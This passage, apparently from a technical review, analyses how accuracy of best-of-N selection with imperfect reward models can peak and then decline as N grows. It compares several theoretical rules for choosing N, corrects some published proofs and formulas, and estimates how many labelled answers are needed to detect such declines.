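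That disadvantage disappears for right-or-wrong answers. If no answer is more than C times as likely under the ideal source as under the generator, the first term shrinks exponentially, as R·exp(−N/C). The best N is then about C·log(R/ε), or (1/p)·log(1/ε) on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shortfall is again proportional to ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring errors this way. (Block also co-wrote the first paper.) Doubling every score changes ε but not the answer best-of-N submits. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons of two answers, so the numerical size of a "true" reward may mean little.

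They instead measure how often the scores and the true rewards disagree about which of two random samples is better, with half weight when only one of them gives a tie. They judge the result by its win rate, the chance that the submitted answer beats a random sample, with ties counting half. Let e be the rate of disagreement. Up to a constant, the shortfall in win rate is at most

N·e·log(1/e) + E(N/log(1/e))

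where E(M) is the part of the ideal source's probability that remains out of reach when no answer can become more than M times as likely as under the generator. For right-or-wrong answers, E(M) is 1 − pM until M reaches 1/p, and zero after that. The best N is therefore about (1/p)·log(1/e).

Sriraman and Block also proved that no method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a much better win rate. Best-of-N is therefore close to optimal by this standard when N is well chosen, although too large an N still does harm. The two papers differ mainly on graded rewards, where a few badly overrated answers can greatly lower the average reward while hardly changing the win rate. For right-or-wrong answers, the win rate is (A(N) + 1 − p)/2, so it rises and falls with accuracy, and both papers find best-of-N close to optimal when N is well chosen.

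The earlier model with overscored answers, where p is 0.1 and one answer in 1,000 outscores every correct one, shows how useful these rules are. Suppose that correct answers score 1, ordinary wrong ones score 0, and overscored ones score just above 1. Then ε² is about 0.001 and e is about 0.0011. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the rules suggest:

| Rule | Suggested N | Accuracy at that N |
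|---|---|---|
| Exact formula for this model | 44 | 94.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, general case | 106 | 89.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, right-or-wrong answers | 35 | 94.2% |
| Sriraman and Block | 68 | 93.4% |

The suggested sample sizes are reasonable, though they depend on the constants. The guarantees are much looser. At N = 35, with the constants again set to 1, they limit the shortfall to about 22 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is 6. Doubling all the scores would change the second and third suggestions to 23 and 18 samples and leave the fourth unchanged, which supports the objection to ε.

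Huang and colleagues confirmed the decline in experiments but did not test the formula's best N against measured peaks. They drew 20,000 answers per question and simulated best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator on GSM8K, the change in accuracy from one sample to 8,192 ranged from −5.6 percent with the smallest of four reward models to +13.1 percent with the largest. Whether a given N is too large therefore depends on the verifier.

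### An equation for the peak, and how many solutions it has

Khalaf and colleagues derived an equation for the peak itself. Treating N as a continuous number and differentiating the integral for A(N) gives the condition

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N·ln u is negative below rank e^(−1/N), roughly 1 − 1/N, and positive above it. As N grows, weight moves from the lower ranks to the higher ones, and at a peak the precision lost equals the precision gained. In the three-band example, the solution is 43.1, which rounds to the true peak of 43.

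Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates Q(u) from samples whose scores and true quality are known, then solves this equation numerically. It located the peaks in their experiments, where they knew the true quality of every response. A user without quality labels would first have to collect them.

The paper also claims that the average true quality of the winner has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. The variant of the three-band example in which the top-scoring one answer in a million is always correct disproves this. Local precision is 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 1 in successive bands, so accuracy is

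A(N) = 1 − 0.8·0.999999^N + 0.7·0.999^N − 0.6·0.9^N

| N | 1 | 43 | 1,000 | 6,800 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36% | 86% | 46% | 21% | 28% | 71% | over 99% |

Accuracy rises to a peak near N = 43, falls to a low point near N = 6,800, then rises again, so the equation has two solutions. A search that checks the slope only at N = 1 and N = 1,000,000 finds accuracy rising at both and could miss the peak.

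The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The theorem implies that when a fixed function of rank is averaged under the winner's density, the average changes sign no more often as N grows than the function does as rank increases. The proof applies this to Q(u)·(1/N + ln u), which changes sign only once for each N but isn't fixed, because it depends on N.

The claim does hold if local precision has at most one turning point, as Gui and colleagues proved. They work with the gain from one more sample, which depends on changes in local precision that stay the same for every N. In the four-band example, the gain is

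0.06·0.9^N − 0.0007·0.999^N + 0.0000008·0.999999^N

The three terms are positive, negative and positive. Their signs change twice in sequence, so the sum can change sign at most twice, by a version of Descartes' rule of signs.

Khalaf and colleagues also classify curves by the slope of true quality at the lowest and highest ranks. If true quality rises at the bottom and falls at the top, they predict that the winner's quality will first rise with N and then fall. This prediction can fail even when local precision has only one peak. Suppose precision rises from 0.5 to 0.6 over the bottom tenth of ranks and then falls steadily to 0.2. Drawing a second sample already lowers accuracy, because the choice between two samples depends on the whole ranking, not just the lowest ranks.

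### Formulas that assume a distribution

Given a distribution for the scores or answers, one can estimate a peak from a few numbers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) does this for a regression problem, where each answer is a number instead of text. A trained model's predictions are normally distributed with variance s². Their average differs from the truth by a and from the value the judge scores highest by b. The judge's score for each prediction is the negative of its squared distance from that highest-scoring value.

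The system in this model doesn't always submit the prediction with the highest score. It picks at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each score divided by a temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, while a temperature of zero gives best-of-N. If t is the temperature divided by 2s², the expected squared error at high temperatures is approximately

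a² + s² − (C₁/t)(1 − 1/N) + (C₂/t²)(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)

where C₁ = 2ab + s² and C₂ = C₁ + b². The third term is the benefit of selection, and the last is a correction that grows with the judge's bias. If C₁ and C₂ are positive and t is below t* = 3C₂/C₁, setting the derivative with respect to 1/N to zero gives the best number of samples:

N ≈ (4/3) · t*/(t* − t)

(The paper also prints an approximation with 2 in place of 4/3, which doesn't follow from the expression above.)

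Suppose predictions average to the truth with a variance of 1, but the judge gives its highest score to a value five units away. Then t* is 78, and at t = 26 the best N is 2. The expected error falls from 1 to about 0.98 with two samples, then returns to nearly 1 with very many samples. When the value the judge scores highest is close to the truth, the formula gives no finite best N in the range where it applies, and more samples keep reducing the error.

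This formula holds only at high temperature, so it doesn't locate the peak for best-of-N, which selects at zero temperature. There, the winning sample approaches the judge's preferred value as N grows. In the example, its squared error therefore approaches 25, compared with 1 for a single sample. If the judge's preferred value equals the true value, the squared error instead shrinks in proportion to 1/N².

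Halder and Pehlevan also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as judge, and found error was lowest at a finite number of samples. With a much better verifier that checked each step, error fell almost steadily as more samples were drawn. They describe these results as qualitative support. The text answers have no direct equivalent of a, b or s, so the experiments could not test the predicted number of samples.

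Yano and colleagues give a formula for best-of-N itself, assuming normally distributed scores. Let correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and let wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. To a first approximation, the highest of n normal scores is the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If wrong answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, their highest score catches up with that of the correct ones at

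n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This point comes after the peak, and the paper presents it as a rough crossover point, not the exact optimum. In the earlier example with means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the formula gives about 2,980 samples, but accuracy peaks at about 25. By n*, accuracy has dropped from 87 to 72 percent.

A small error in estimating the spreads can also change the predicted n* by orders of magnitude. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.4 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 268,000, and if it were 1.6, n* would be about 260.

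Yano and colleagues used this formula to build a stopping rule that needs no labels. The rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores of the samples drawn so far and treats the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other distribution has the wider spread, the rule uses n* to decide whether to stop before the planned number of samples. They report that the rule worked in their experiments.

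The rule can't detect when the fit misidentifies the groups of scores, because scores alone don't show which answers are correct. If the verifier gives a common misconception the highest scores, the fit may treat answers with that misconception as correct. Two groups of scores may also reflect a difference in format or length instead of correctness.

### Whether, where and how fast accuracy turns down

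Gui and colleagues separate three questions that a single predicted N would combine. Whether accuracy can fall depends on whether local precision falls anywhere. The N at which accuracy falls depends on the ranks involved, and how fast it falls depends on the size of the flaw and how quickly extra samples reach it.

The researchers' test for the first question, tail excess, is the average local precision above a chosen rank minus the base accuracy. A negative value means that the top-scored answers are right less often than answers picked at random, and it triggers the limit on N that they tested on held-out questions.

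Tail excess can miss a decline that leaves accuracy above the base rate. In the original three-band example, answers above rank 0.99 are correct 83 percent of the time, an excess of 47 points over the base rate, yet accuracy falls after 43 samples. Above rank 0.999, the excess is −16 points, so the test detects the flaw only if the band is narrow enough.

The nine tests in which such a limit clearly helped had only 32 answers per question, so they provide no evidence about peaks beyond 32 samples. In the experiment with 256 answers per question, the only clear peak was at four samples, for the Tulu reward model without the question. Accuracy then dropped by 3.2 to 8.8 percentage points (95 percent interval).

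Other apparent peaks in that experiment were less meaningful, because the highest point on a measured curve is a peak only if the drop after it is larger than the noise. Accuracy was highest at 64 samples with the question included, and at 96 with the question's text hidden but the usual format kept. In the second case, the drop by N = 256 was only 0.8 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 2.3. Even some simulated verifiers with exponential-type errors appeared to have peaks, although the theory rules out peaks for such verifiers.

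The methods differ in what they require and in how directly anyone has tested them:

| Method | What it requires | What it gives | Test on real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | True quality at several values of N | A fitted curve with one peak | A form chosen on results up to N = 1,000 still fitted at 60,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | The size of scoring errors and the rarity of good answers | A rough N with a guarantee | Accuracy declined, but they did not compare peak positions |
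| Sriraman and Block | The rate of misordered pairs and the rarity of good answers | A similar guarantee for win rate | The argument is a mathematical proof |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Quality at every rank that matters | Turning points of the curve | It located peaks where they knew the quality of every response |
| Halder and Pehlevan | The distribution of answers and the judge's bias | The best N for high-temperature selection | A finite best N existed, with no test of its value |
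| Yano and colleagues | The mean and spread of the scores in each group | A crossover later than the peak | They report that a stopping rule using it worked |
| Gui and colleagues | Labels for the top-scored answers | A warning and a limit on N | The limit clearly helped in nine of 130 tests |

### Why small experiments can't settle it

Dorner and colleagues proved that extending an accuracy curve measured with a few samples can't reliably predict accuracy with more samples without further assumptions. For any verifier whose accuracy doesn't tend to 1 as the number of samples N grows, any number n, and any margin of error, there is a second verifier whose accuracy stays within that margin of the first's for every N up to n but tends to 0 afterwards. There is also a third whose accuracy stays equally close up to n but tends to 1 afterwards.

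A small change to the ranking can barely affect accuracy at small N but determine it at large N. Suppose we take a group of wrong answers that makes up one in 10,000 of all answers and move it to the top of the ranking. At N = 100, the top-scored sample comes from this group less than 1 percent of the time, so accuracy changes by less than one percentage point. At N = 10,000, it comes from the group 63 percent of the time, and as N grows further, that share approaches 100 percent and accuracy tends to 0. If we move correct answers to the top instead, accuracy tends to 1. With a small enough group, the difference would be too small to detect up to any chosen N.

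If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy never falls, which rules out the first possibility. The second remains because the third verifier can also have a concave curve, so small-N results still give no useful upper limit on accuracy at large N. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar result for rejection sampling. If the curve is concave and accuracy is still rising at the largest budget measured, the same measurements fit both a verifier that improves no further and one that becomes perfect.

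The successful forecast by Gao and colleagues is consistent with this proof. Their reward models' errors continued to follow a regular pattern between 1,000 and 60,000 samples. The proof shows that the results up to N = 1,000 could not have guaranteed this, and another verifier's errors might not stay regular.

Iyengar compared two ways of forecasting from a small labelled pilot. One was a model that estimates question difficulty and the verifier's error rates or score distributions from the pilot. The other simply fitted a power law to the pilot's results. The table gives the mean error in percentage points for values of N beyond the pilot:

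| What the verifier does | Largest N | Iyengar's model | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated accept/reject verifier, maths and programming | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Public tests, CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| Original tests, HumanEval | about 128 | 1.69 | 2.13 |
| Accepts software patches above a threshold | 16 | 2.74 | 6.70 |
| Picks the highest-scored software patch | 16 | 3.28 | 1.58 |

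The model predicted accuracy best whenever the verifier only accepted or rejected patches. Accuracy then levels off at the verifier's precision, which depends on error rates that an ordinary pilot can measure. The power law had no such ceiling, so it kept predicting growth. For top-score selection, the result depends on the highest scores, which a pilot of two to six patches per issue hardly samples. Even estimates taken directly from each issue's pilot results were more accurate than the model in this case, with a mean error of 2.11 points.

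None of these comparisons tests whether a peak can be predicted. The curves in the accept/reject cases should level off rather than fall, and the test of top-score selection stopped at 16 samples. The power law's smaller error in that test shows that it followed the early part of the curve better, but doesn't show that it could have predicted a decline.

A model can also identify a good option without forecasting accuracy precisely. On CodeContests, Iyengar used pilot data to choose among 13 ways of dividing a budget between generators. The largest forecast error among the 13 averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but the chosen option was only 0.2 to 1.2 points worse than the best one. Most of the forecast error was common to all 13 options, so it didn't change their order. When choosing N, the error from an unseen flaw in the top ranks would not cancel, because the flaw lowers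 accuracy at large N and barely affects it at small N.

### How many labelled answers are enough

When N is large, the top-scored of N samples comes from the top 1/N of ranks 63 percent of the time. A pool of M answers to one question contains about M/N answers from that band. Estimating the fraction of them that are correct to within about 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, requires roughly 100 answers from the band, so the pool must contain about 100N answers.

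A narrower flaw inside the band can still matter. A flaw must cover at least about 0.05/N of the ranks to be able to change accuracy by 5 percentage points. To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one answer from a band that narrow, the pool needs about 60N answers:

| N | Pool with about 100 answers in the top 1/N | Pool likely to include a flaw that could cost 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 600 |
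| 100 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |

A single wrong answer at the top could be due to chance, so one answer from a flawed band is only a first warning. The first pool size is therefore the safer guide.

To estimate the average curve over many questions, a tester can spread the pool of answers across them, as long as each question has at least N answers. With 500 questions and 256 answers each, the top 1/256 of ranks contains 500 answers, enough to estimate their average precision to within about 4 percentage points. The average doesn't show which questions are affected, because each question contributes only one of those answers.

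Most answers in the pool need a score but no label. For one question with 100,000 scored answers and N up to 1,000, you can label the top 100, then 100 from ranks 101 to 200, 100 from ranks 201 to 400, and so on, doubling the end rank each time. This takes about 1,100 labels. Weighting the fraction of correct answers in each group by the chance that the group contains the winner gives an estimate of A(N) for every N up to 1,000, including any peak in that range.
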